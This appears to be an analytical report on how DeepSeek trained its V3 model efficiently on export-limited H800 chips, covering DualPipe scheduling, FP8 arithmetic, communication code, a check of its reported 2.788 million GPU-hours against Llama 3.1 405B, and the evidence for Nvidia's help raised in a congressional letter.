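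DualPipe pairs a batch on its backward pass (A) with a different batch on its forward pass (B). In simplified form, one round goes like this:

| The chip calculates | Meanwhile the network carries |
|---|---|
| A: errors back through the experts | B: tokens out to their experts |
| A: corrections to the experts, then B: the experts' forward step | A: errors from the experts back to the tokens' own chips |
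| A: errors back through attention, then corrections to it | B: the experts' results back to the tokens' own chips |
| B: attention in the next layer | A: errors out to the experts of the layer below |

Each row's calculation uses only data that arrived during earlier rows, so it can run at the same time as the transfers in that row. DeepSeek reports that, within such a pair, it could fully overlap both the expert traffic and the transfers between pipeline stages with calculation.

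Every chip needs a forward and a backward batch at the same time, so DualPipe feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends. Each chip therefore holds one stage from the first half of the model and one from the second half, and the cluster stores every stage twice. The second copy takes relatively little memory because the experts are spread over 64 chips, leaving only about 640 million expert parameters per chip for each stage.

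Some stages of a pipeline also sit idle while it fills and empties. DeepSeek compares this idle time (the "bubble") for three schedules. *P* is the number of stages, *F* is the time for a forward pass through one stage, *B* is the time for a complete backward pass, *W* is the part of *B* spent on corrections, and *FB* is the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap. The last column is an invented example with *P* = 16, *F* = 1, *B* = 2, *W* = 1 and *FB* = 3. Because *FB* equals *F* + *B*, the example assumes that overlapping saves no time.

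| Schedule | Idle time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1F1B, a standard schedule | (*P* − 1)(*F* + *B*) | 45 |
| ZB1P, a "zero bubble" schedule | (*P* − 1)(*F* + *B* − 2*W*) | 15 |
| DualPipe | (*P*/2 − 1)(*FB* + *B* − 3*W*) | 14 |

In this example, DualPipe is hardly better than ZB1P, so its main advantage must come from the overlap, which makes *FB* smaller than *F* + *B*. Zhao and colleagues measured about 2 seconds of idle time in a 20-second training step.

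The same approach works on H100s, which have full-speed NVLink. NVIDIA reports that expert traffic between servers takes 40 to 60 per cent of training time on H100s before any optimisation. Better communication code cuts this to 30 to 40 per cent, and a schedule modelled on DualPipe's pairing cuts it to less than 5 per cent.

### Making it fit in memory

Overlapping two batches takes memory, and so does avoiding tensor parallelism, because each chip then has to hold whole tables and all their intermediate results. NVIDIA estimates that for a model of this kind the intermediate results alone can exceed 130 gigabytes per chip in a 16-bit format, while the H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

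DeepSeek saved memory in several ways. It recalculated the results of some operations that took little compute during the backward pass, instead of storing them from the forward pass. It kept many of the remaining intermediate results in eight bits. The optimiser, the part of the software that decides how far to adjust each parameter, keeps two running averages per parameter, and DeepSeek stored these in 16 bits instead of 32. It also moved a smoothed copy of the model, used to monitor progress, to the servers' ordinary memory.

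These memory savings are partly an indirect way to cope with the slow NVLink, because they let DeepSeek avoid tensor parallelism. But Nvidia's engineers needed similar savings on the H100, including some of the same recalculations. The memory they freed by training in eight-bit precision let them overlap communication with arithmetic.

### The communication code

DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each H800 for communication. These blocks pass data between InfiniBand and NVLink, copy it in and out of buffers, and add up the results that come back from the experts.

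The sending chip transmits a token over InfiniBand to the chip in the same position in the target server, so chip 3 in one server always sends to chip 3 in another. That chip then forwards the token over NVLink to the chip that holds the expert. To return the results, one chip in each server adds up the experts' outputs and sends a single total back over InfiniBand.

The code divides the 20 blocks into ten channels. In each channel, separate groups of threads simultaneously send over InfiniBand, forward from InfiniBand to NVLink, and receive from NVLink. The code resizes these groups as the load changes. DeepSeek also wrote some instructions in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, and tuned the size of the data chunks so that communication would use less of the cache it shares with the arithmetic.

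Sending between chips in matching positions also suits the network DeepSeek built. It has eight separate planes, one for each chip position in a server, so a large cluster needs two layers of switches instead of three. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it costs $4,390 per connected chip, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. When they trained V3 on this network and on a conventional single-plane one, the speeds differed by only about 0.1 per cent, so the planes saved money on switches but did not reduce GPU-hours.

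In Nvidia's tests on 64 H100s, with tokens of V3's size, sending tokens to their experts took 9.2 milliseconds with standard code and 4.6 with Nvidia's HybridEP, which uses the same kind of two-stage route. But Nvidia also found that reserving 20 of a chip's processor blocks for communication made its main arithmetic roughly 20 per cent less efficient. DeepSeek accepted a similar loss because it would have lost more by waiting for the network. It has asked chip makers to move the communication work to separate circuits.

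### Training with eight-bit numbers

Most of V3's arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which an H800 can in theory do twice as fast in the 8-bit format FP8 as in the 16-bit format BF16. Eight-bit numbers also take half the time to send. DeepSeek says V3 was the first demonstration that FP8 training works on an extremely large model.

In the eight-bit format DeepSeek used, one bit gives the sign, four set the scale and three hold the digits. This leaves only eight steps between any number and its double, so rounding can change a value by about 6 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent in BF16. The range is also narrow. The largest value is 448, and anything below about 0.001 becomes zero.

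Software usually handles the narrow range by multiplying a whole table by a factor that brings its largest entry to 448. This works badly when a few entries are far larger than the rest, as is common in language models. For example, if a table's largest entry is 1,000, every entry smaller than about 0.002 becomes zero.

DeepSeek solved this by using many scaling factors. It divided the 7,168 numbers that represent each token into 56 groups of 128 and scaled each group separately, so that an unusually large number affects only the other 127 in its group. It scaled the parameters in blocks of 128 by 128. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision, including attention and the calculation that picks the experts. It sent tokens to their experts in FP8 but returned the results in BF16.

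The shape of the groups affected whether training worked. Part of the backward pass adds up numbers across tokens instead of within one token, so DeepSeek had to do extra work to regroup them. It tried to avoid this by also using square blocks for the errors that pass from layer to layer. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, training with these blocks broke down within about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that the errors vary too much from token to token for several tokens to share a factor.

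#### Adding up the products

A second problem is the H800's limited precision when adding. When the chip multiplies two tables of numbers, each entry in the result is a sum of thousands of products. In FP8 mode, the tensor cores, the circuits that do this work, keep only about 14 binary digits of the running total. When a total reaches 1,000, it can change only in steps of 1/16, and the circuits drop anything smaller. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found a maximum error of nearly 2 per cent.

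DeepSeek therefore stops the running total after every 128 products and moves it to the chip's general-purpose circuits, which add it to a 32-bit total. The scaling factors also change every 128 numbers, so the software applies them in the same step. Two groups of threads alternate, so that one keeps the tensor cores busy while the other moves its totals. An interval of 128 products was the shortest that improved accuracy significantly without noticeably slowing the chip.

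#### The test against 16 bits

To test its FP8 training method, DeepSeek trained two pairs of models, using mostly FP8 for one model in each pair and BF16 for the other. The smaller models had about 16 billion parameters each and were trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The larger ones had about 230 billion each and were trained on 0.9 trillion. In both pairs, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with BF16, a difference DeepSeek considers within the random variation between training runs.

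This is good evidence that FP8 did no serious damage, but it does not rule out minor damage. In the small experiment described above, DeepSeek's preferred way of balancing the experts improved the loss by only about 0.2 per cent, and the company treated that difference as real. The 0.25 per cent is an upper limit for the whole run, though, so the final gap may have been much smaller. The larger pair was also trained on only 6 per cent as many tokens as V3. DeepSeek had no 16-bit version of the full model for comparison, since training one would have used up most of the savings, but it reports that V3's training never became unstable enough to require going back to an earlier version.

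### Which steps answer the H800's slow links

| Step | Main limit it addresses | With full-speed NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism | The H800's NVLink | Less necessary; NVIDIA uses a little |
| Four servers per token | InfiniBand | At least as useful |
| DualPipe | Mainly InfiniBand | NVIDIA uses a similar schedule |
| Communication code | InfiniBand and NVLink | NVIDIA uses DeepSeek's published code |
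| Memory savings | 80 gigabytes of memory | NVIDIA uses similar ones |
| FP8 with many scaling factors | Arithmetic speed and memory | NVIDIA uses a similar method |
| Bias for each expert | Uneven loads | Equally useful |

The division isn't exact. FP8 also shortens transfers over NVLink, and DualPipe hides both NVLink and InfiniBand traffic. But Nvidia's engineers, who had no export limit to work around, used much the same techniques for the same model.

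The speeds are also close. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, each H800 processed about 1,540 tokens per second, while Nvidia reports 1,412 for each H100. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Nvidia, because its software has to work for many models, while DeepSeek could tune its own for one. Still, it suggests the slow NVLink reduced DeepSeek's speed very little once these techniques were in place.

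This weakens one part of Moolenaar's argument. If Nvidia's staff helped with the four-server limit, DualPipe or FP8, they helped DeepSeek use Hopper chips well, and the same advice would have helped an owner of H100s. Only help with avoiding tensor parallelism, or with getting more out of NVLink, would have addressed the limit that set the H800 apart. Neither of DeepSeek's papers gives the GPU-hours saved by each technique, so even someone who knew which techniques Nvidia had worked on could not calculate the savings from its help.

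### What later models kept

DeepSeek's V4 models use much of the same design (DeepSeek, 2026). The largest, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. DeepSeek kept multi-token prediction, the shared and routed experts, and the bias that balances the experts. It trained the models with an adjusted version of DualPipe. It replaced the attention method with two new ones that need far less computation and memory for long texts.

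DeepSeek also lowered precision further. The models from the main training run still use mostly FP8, but the finished versions store their experts in four bits, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. DeepSeek introduced the four-bit format during the later stages of training.

V4-Pro no longer has the four-server limit. DeepSeek writes that it redesigned how it divides the model among chips to keep training efficient without the limit. V4-Pro's experts are also wider than V3's, which probably helped because a wider expert does more arithmetic for each byte sent to and from it. The number of operations per byte is twice the expert's width, or 4,096 for V3 and 6,144 for V4-Pro.

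DeepSeek turned this ratio into a rule for chip designers. For V4-Pro, a chip needs one gigabyte per second of link bandwidth for about every 6 trillion operations per second to hide the expert traffic behind computation. Bandwidth above that threshold brings little benefit. By the same rule, an export limit on bandwidth slows training only if it pushes the chip below the threshold, which developers can lower by changing the model.

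## What the figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours measures

The 2.788 million GPU-hours in Moolenaar's letter are the chip time for the one training run that produced the released version of DeepSeek-V3. The figure is believable. Meta needed about eleven times as many GPU-hours to train a comparable model on unrestricted chips, but nearly all of the difference is because V3 uses far fewer parameters on each token. DeepSeek's H800s did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's H100s.

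### How the total adds up

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the total into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token. Context extension then trains it on longer texts, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. In post-training, DeepSeek teaches the model to answer users well, first with example answers and then with rewards for good ones. The times in the third column are based on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which uses 49,152 GPU-hours a day.

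| Stage | GPU-hours | Time on 2,048 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 54.2 days | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | 2.4 days | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 2.4 hours | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 days | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek probably calculated the pre-training figure instead of adding up recorded chip time. It reports using 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two gives exactly 2,664,000. The speed that Zhao and colleagues measured, 272.8 billion tokens a day, gives almost the same result, about 2,667,000.

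A total calculated this way may leave out time lost to broken hardware. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of that time on useful training. DeepSeek had an eighth as many chips, so at the same failure rate per chip it would have had about 50 unexpected interruptions in its own 54 days of pre-training. If it lost 10 per cent of its time to them, the true pre-training figure would be about 300,000 GPU-hours higher.

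DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, and the $5.576 million is what the GPU-hours would have cost at an assumed rent of $2 each. That was a reasonable price. In April 2026 the cloud company RunPod charged between $2.49 and $2.69 for an hour on an H100, according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). At $2.69 an hour, V3's training would have cost $7.5 million.

### What DeepSeek left out

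In the paragraph that gives the total, DeepSeek says the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs to test architectures, algorithms and data.

Those trial runs took substantial computing time. The larger pair of models in DeepSeek's FP8 test were about the size of DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model. Zhao and colleagues estimate that V2 took 155 billion operations per token, compared with 250 billion for V3. At V3's speed, training both models on 0.9 trillion tokens each would have taken about 200,000 GPU-hours altogether, or 7 per cent of the official total. The model that used 16-bit numbers probably ran more slowly, so the real figure may be higher. These two models were half of those in the FP8 test, which covered only one technique.

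The 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training also look incomplete. DeepSeek trained some of V3's reasoning on answers from a model in the R1 series, but its table has no entry for training that model or generating those answers.

DeepSeek published R1's own cost later in 2025, in an article in the journal Nature. The January version of the paper had not included it, CTV News reported. The figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) are:

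- 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, which took 512 H800s about 198 hours;
- 5,000 to create example answers; and
- 41,000 for R1 itself, which took the same 512 chips about 80 hours.

That makes 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek also tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips, and the table of H800 hours does not include those tests.

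The $294,000 covers only turning V3 into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is on top of about $6 million for V3 itself. The official totals for the two models add up to 2.935 million GPU-hours and $5.87 million, so R1 added about 5 per cent. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* understated R1's training time by giving it as 80 hours, which was only the last stage.

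DeepSeek's total spending is unclear, but it was much more than $6 million. The network connecting the 2,048 H800s would alone have cost about $9 million, by Zhao and colleagues' estimate of $4,390 per chip. Renting that many chips for a year at $2 an hour would cost $36 million, before salaries, and V3's official run would take up less than two months of that year. Outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. If DeepSeek has tens of thousands of restricted chips, as the committee alleges, they would greatly increase its total spending but not change how long V3's final run took.

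### How fast each chip worked

A simple calculation shows whether the GPU-hours are plausible. In the forward pass, each parameter the model uses on a token takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes two of each, one pair for the errors and one for the corrections. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

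Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion seconds of chip time. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each H800.

In a guide to benchmarking Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA gives the H100's maximum rate as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8. The H800 has the same limits, so V3's training achieved about 35 per cent of the BF16 maximum, or 17 per cent of the FP8 maximum.

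Zhao and colleagues report somewhat higher utilisation because the rule of six leaves out part of the computation. In attention, the model also multiplies tokens' numbers with one another, and these multiplications involve no parameters. They can be counted for all possible pairs of tokens or only for the pairs that matter, which are about half of the total because V3 relates each token only to earlier ones.

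| Method of counting | Trillion operations per second | Share of 16-bit maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Six per parameter, no attention between tokens | 343 | 35% |
| Plus attention to earlier tokens only | 385 | 39% |
| Plus attention between all pairs | 432 | 44% |

The middle row is the best measure of useful work. Developers often also use the method in the last row, so two models' utilisation figures are comparable only if both developers counted the same way.

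All of these percentages overstate how fully V3's training used the chips, because DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8 but compares the speed with the 16-bit maximum. A speed of 385 trillion operations per second is only 19 per cent of the FP8 maximum. A fair figure would lie between 19 and 39 per cent, because attention and some other parts of V3 ran in higher precision.

None of this requires exceptional or secret chips. DeepSeek's figure can also be checked without relying on its measurements of its own cluster. Nvidia's engineers later reached 1,412 tokens per second per chip on H100s. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, which is within 10 per cent of DeepSeek's figure.

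Outsiders still have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but they can't tell from the finished model how much text it was trained on. If DeepSeek had used 50% more text than it reported, the run would have taken 50% more GPU-hours.

### The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 is the best American comparison, because Meta published all the figures needed for the calculation. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that also covers the two larger versions, gives the largest model's training time as 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s.

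| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | up to 16,384 H100s |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Operations, at six per parameter | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million* | 30.84 million |
| Trillion operations per second per chip | 343 | 341 |
| Share of 16-bit maximum | 35% | 35% |

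*Pre-training only.

Llama used 10.9 times as many parameters per token as V3 and was trained on 5 per cent more tokens. These two differences account for the whole gap in GPU-hours, since the speed per chip was practically the same.

The match is partly luck. Meta reports that its chips each ran at 400 trillion operations per second when it used 16,384 of them for ordinary pre-training. At that speed the run would have taken about 26 million GPU-hours, so the 30.84 million probably include interruptions and later stages of training, which the V3 figure in the table does not. While training was running, Meta's chips each did between 380 and 430 trillion operations per second, depending on the stage. DeepSeek's each did 385 or 432 trillion, depending on the method of counting. The two companies are close by either method, but the figures don't show that DeepSeek was slightly ahead.

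### What the comparison says about the chip

DeepSeek got about as much arithmetic out of a chip with slowed-down links as Meta got out of the unrestricted version, even though a mixture of experts usually runs less efficiently than a model that uses all its parameters. In tests with small models, *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that utilisation fell from 35.7 per cent with a single expert to 22.0 per cent with 32. Models with 32 experts typically needed 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as single-expert models trained for just as long.

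DeepSeek also had to do without tensor parallelism, which Meta used across eight chips in every configuration it lists for the 405B model.

But DeepSeek had two advantages over Meta. It used FP8, while Meta reports its utilisation for 16-bit training, and it had far fewer chips to coordinate. Meta's utilisation fell from 43 to 41 per cent when it went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, because each group of chips had less work per step. So DeepSeek's engineering made the H800 match the H100 as Meta used it in 2024, but an H100 may be able to do better.

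### Why the total is so low

The engineering does not explain why V3 needed so few GPU-hours compared with Llama. If worse engineering had halved the H800s' speed, pre-training would have taken 5.3 million GPU-hours, still only about a sixth of Meta's total. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, training a model like Llama 3.1 405B on its 2,048 chips would have taken about 20 months.

DeepSeek had already used a mixture of experts in V2, which has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them per token. V3 uses the same design at a larger scale.

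V3 saves compute by using fewer parameters per token, and its published scores are still about as good as Llama's. The two companies tested their models somewhat differently, so small differences in their scores mean little.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 50.7 |
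| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 88.6 |

The model's design does not fully explain these scores. DeepSeek also released V3 five months after Llama 3.1, chose different training data and used R1's reasoning to train V3. These factors affect how good the model is for a given amount of computation, but not the amount itself, which depends on the number of parameters used per token and the number of tokens.

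This limits what the figure can show about Nvidia's help. Nvidia's engineers could most plausibly have helped by making V3 train faster on each H800. Even if they had doubled its speed, a very generous assumption, they would have saved DeepSeek about 2.7 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on its cluster. That is still only a small part of the 28-million-GPU-hour gap between V3 and Llama.

### The comparison with US developers

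In the letter published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar adds that V3's total is less than US developers "typically require for frontier-scale models". This is clearly true for Meta, where even the mid-sized Llama 3.1 70B took 7.0 million GPU-hours, two and a half times V3's total. Only the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, took less than V3, at 1.46 million.

The comparison is harder for the companies whose models were the frontier in 2024, because OpenAI and Anthropic have given only rough amounts in dollars. Lyons (2025), in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, collected several of them:

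- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million and said it was more than that.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of current models at $100 million and said some then in training would cost closer to $1 billion.
- Amodei later wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he called a mid-sized model, had cost "a few $10M's".
- Anthropic gave a figure of tens of millions of dollars for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in 2025.

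Neither Altman nor Amodei explained what the larger figures included. Lyons shows that $100 million could be the cost of chip time for one run, since 30,000 chips at $3 an hour for 50 days would cost $108 million. The figure could also include failed experiments, data and salaries. Lyons cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that research staff account for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a model.

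The companies also had reasons to choose different figures. Lyons suggests that quoting a high cost helps American chief executives raise money and discourage competitors, while quoting a low one makes the engineers at a Chinese company short of chips look good. Investors who set DeepSeek's $5.6 million against Altman's $100 million were therefore probably comparing different things. Nvidia lost about half a trillion dollars of market value on 27 January 2025, and Lyons thinks the table in DeepSeek's paper played a key part.

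Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably the fairest comparison among the closed models, because Amodei gave its cost in response to the interest in DeepSeek's figure. If "a few" tens of millions of dollars means $30 million, and Anthropic paid $2 to $3 an hour for a chip like the H100, the model took 10 to 15 million GPU-hours, roughly four to five times as many as V3. This is a guess, since Anthropic may have counted more than the final run, and may have used other chips, which can do a very different amount of work in an hour.

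Moolenaar's comparison is therefore probably correct, though "typically" overstates how much published evidence there is. But the comparison does not support his conclusion. V3 needed less chip time than Llama because of how DeepSeek designed it, and Meta could have trained a similar model on its H100s in about the same number of hours.

### Training runs since then

Published training costs depend heavily on which stages of training the developer includes. DeepScaleR, a 2025 project that built on a DeepSeek model, reported a cost of about $4,500 for 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. Like the $294,000 figure for R1, this excludes the cost of training the starting model.

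*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, gives GPU-hours for each stage of training, as DeepSeek did for V3. The total is about 53,000 hours on Nvidia's H200, mostly for further training of an existing model. The developers left out tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations (trial runs that change one part of a model to see its effect), so DeepSeek's exclusions were not unusual. But they counted start-up and recovery time in the long-text stage, which DeepSeek apparently did not. Training on example answers took about a third of their total, compared with 0.2 per cent for all of V3's post-training.

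DeepSeek's V4 models of 2026 are more useful for a comparison with large models trained from scratch. DeepSeek has published how many tokens they were trained on and how many parameters they use per token, which is enough for a rough estimate. The last column assumes that H800s would train these models at the speed they reached with V3.

| Model | Parameters per token | Tokens | Operations | Estimated H800 hours |
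|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million (reported) |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million |

V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as V3, but only a quarter as many as Llama 3.1 405B. V4-Flash took about a quarter fewer than V3. DeepSeek reports that before post-training, V4-Flash beat the corresponding version of V3.2, an improved successor to V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests. By 2026, then, DeepSeek could train a better model than V3 with less computation, mainly by using about a third as many parameters on each token.

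## How much of the work was Nvidia's

Nvidia supplied much of the software DeepSeek-V3 was built on, as it does for almost everyone who trains a model on its chips, and its engineers probably also gave DeepSeek some advice. But no public evidence shows that Nvidia's engineers invented or wrote the methods that made V3 cheap to train. In its papers and code, DeepSeek credits its own staff with most of that work.

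Moolenaar's word "helped" could describe three quite different relationships:

| Kind of help | Example | Public evidence for V3's training |
|---|---|---|
| General software | Libraries that any customer can download | Strong: DeepSeek's released code uses them |
| Advice to one customer | Engineers who tune an AI lab's programs | Moderate: Moolenaar's paraphrase and Nvidia's usual practice |
| Joint development | Nvidia's training project with the French company Mistral | None |

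Moolenaar's argument would be strongest if Nvidia and DeepSeek had done development work together, because DeepSeek might then have been unable to build V3 alone. Nvidia's general software supports the argument least, since every American lab had the same libraries.

### Software that every customer gets

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's programming system, and the libraries that go with it. CUTLASS provides building blocks for multiplying tables of numbers. NVSHMEM lets a chip read and write the memory of chips in other servers, and NCCL moves data between chips in common patterns.

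DeepSeek released some of its infrastructure code in February 2025, so outsiders can check what it took from Nvidia. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) published *DeepGEMM*, code for multiplying FP8 numbers with the many scaling factors that V3 uses. They write that Nvidia's CUTLASS library inspired it, thank the library's developers, and put a whale symbol beside each optimisation that did not come from CUTLASS. One of these optimisations divides tables into pieces of unusual sizes. In their example, this keeps 128 of the chip's 132 processor blocks busy, compared with 112 for standard sizes.

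DeepSeek's earlier code used CUTLASS, Nvidia's public library, more heavily than DeepGEMM does. DeepGEMM was up to 2.7 times as fast as that code on small batches, which are typical of running a finished model, but at most 1.2 times as fast on batches of 4,096 tokens, which are closer to training conditions. If DeepSeek trained V3 with the earlier code, CUTLASS contributed to V3's speed.

DeepSeek's communication code also depended on Nvidia. The installation guide, *Install NVSHMEM*, tells users to download Nvidia's library and apply DeepSeek's own patch, so the standard version evidently did not do everything DeepSeek wanted. The guide also says the project is "neither sponsored nor supported by NVIDIA". This looks like a legal disclaimer, since it appears next to a notice about Nvidia's licence terms, and it reveals little about what Nvidia's engineers told DeepSeek privately.

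### What Nvidia's engineers do for large customers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that the number of engineers Nvidia has assigned to AI labs is "insane". He compared the company's chips to Formula One cars, which many people could drive at a hundred miles an hour but few could push to the limit. He said a lab's model often runs 50 per cent faster, or even two or three times as fast, once Nvidia's engineers have finished with the lab's software. He also said Nvidia had helped Elon Musk's company xAI operate its own systems and could do the same for the drug maker Lilly.

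Huang had a reason to make this help sound valuable, because Patel had just suggested that the biggest AI companies can write their own kernels and may not need Nvidia's software. Huang also measured the benefit in revenue from chips the labs already own, which suggests he was thinking mainly of running models for paying users, not training them.

A team called Developer Technology, or DevTech, does much of this work. It has more than 150 engineers across Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen, Taipei, Seoul and Sydney, according to NVIDIA's *Developer Technology Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement for the first three cities. They "dive deep into customer projects to solve performance bottlenecks", and Nvidia uses what they learn to plan its next chips and software. NVIDIA's *Developer Technology Engineer* (2025), an earlier advertisement for the same three cities, describes engineers working directly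 with important developers, "especially LLM" developers, who build large language models.

Moolenaar's "technology development personnel" are probably members of this team, though the similar name is the only evidence. If so, DeepSeek received a service that Nvidia advertises and offers to other Chinese developers. Such a service also fits the purpose Moolenaar quotes, which is to promote the "ecosystem flywheel". Huang used the same image with Patel.

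Chip makers also tune their software for models that are about to come out. Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026) says AI developers normally give Nvidia and its competitor AMD early versions for this purpose. It adds that DeepSeek had "previously worked closely with Nvidia's technical staff". This is some evidence that the two companies worked together, but Reuters gives no source for it and had reported Moolenaar's letter four weeks earlier, so the statement may be based on the letter.

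"Worked closely" doesn't necessarily refer to training, either. Fortune (2026) uses nearly the same words to describe how DeepSeek and the Chinese chip maker Huawei made DeepSeek's V4 model run on Huawei's processors. A developer can share a finished model for this kind of tuning without giving the chip maker access to its training software.

### Who DeepSeek credits

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says its engineers built HAI-LLM, the software framework that ran the training, "from the ground up". An appendix lists the contributors under research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. It marks people who have since left "our team", which implies that everyone listed had belonged to DeepSeek. The appendix has "Acknowledgments" in its title, but it contains no thanks to anyone outside the company.

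The absence of Nvidia from that list makes joint authorship unlikely, though it is much weaker evidence against advice.

DualPipe is a schedule that overlaps communication with arithmetic. Li, Deng and Liang state in *DualPipe* that the three of them created and developed it. Wenfeng Liang is DeepSeek's founder. The bibliography dblp lists all three names on the 2024 paper that introduced DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, so they had worked on this kind of model before.

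DualPipe's most important outside source was Zero Bubble, a method whose inventors work at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, not at Nvidia. DualPipe gets the idea of postponing the corrections in the backward pass from Zero Bubble, which DeepSeek cites. When DeepSeek released the DualPipe code, *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simple change would remove the need to store the model twice, with little effect on the rest of the schedule.

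#### A bit that DeepSeek had to look up

DeepGEMM offers a direct clue to how DeepSeek's engineers worked. They noticed that a CUTLASS kernel ran faster after an update to Nvidia's compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the chip. They compared the instructions from the two versions and found that one bit alternated across a series of additions. From open-source tools written by outsiders, they learned that this bit controls whether a group of threads gives way to others, and they offered "just a guess" about why that helps. They then wrote a script to change the corresponding bits in their own compiled code, which made some FP8 calculations more than 10 per cent faster.

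Nvidia's compiler engineers could have explained the bit quickly. Perhaps DeepSeek had no contact who knew, or perhaps Nvidia refused to discuss instructions it does not document publicly. An engineer might also have explained it in confidence, but then the remark about guessing would be odd. The remark concerns one optimisation among many, and *DeepGEMM* came out after V3, but it is hard to reconcile with engineers from the two companies writing FP8 code together.

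DeepSeek's requests to chip makers also suggest that it did much of this work itself. In the V3 report, it asks for circuits that add FP8 products more precisely and apply small-group scaling factors, both of which it had to do in software. A partner in joint development would more naturally raise such problems in private, although DeepSeek could have raised them both privately and publicly. The report also notes that Nvidia had already announced support for small scaling groups in Blackwell, its next generation of chips. So the general idea was public, and DeepSeek's contribution was to make it work on Hopper chips without that support.

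#### What joint development looks like

Nvidia develops models jointly with other companies. In 2026 it announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of partners that work on its open models. According to Classmethod's *I picked up 7 interesting sessions from GTC 2026 on-demand sessions*, the coalition's members include Mistral, Perplexity and Cursor, and its first project is to pre-train a model with Mistral. Nvidia names its partners in the coalition and wants the work publicized.

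Nvidia would have had good political reasons to keep a similar project with DeepSeek quiet. But Moolenaar has read the company's records, and he doesn't mention a joint development agreement, an exchange of code or an Nvidia engineer on DeepSeek's training team.

### What DeepSeek could already do in May 2024

Bloomberg dates the communications between the two companies from June 2024. DeepSeek had released V2 the month before, and it already contained many of V3's main ideas, including the compressed attention method, the combination of shared and routed experts, and a limit on how widely a token's experts could be spread. Volcengine's *DeepSeek 开源周(二)*, a Chinese engineering post, lists the settings that changed for V3. The number of routed experts per token rose from six to eight, and the number of expert groups a token could use rose from three to four.

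More importantly for Moolenaar's argument, DeepSeek trained V2 on H800s without tensor parallelism. In its V2 paper, DeepSeek lists reduced communication as an advantage of this approach and describes a pipeline of 16 stages, the same number as for V3. Avoiding tensor parallelism was the one major step that mainly addressed the H800's slow NVLink. If Bloomberg's date marks the start of the relationship, DeepSeek had taken that step before Nvidia's engineers could have suggested it.

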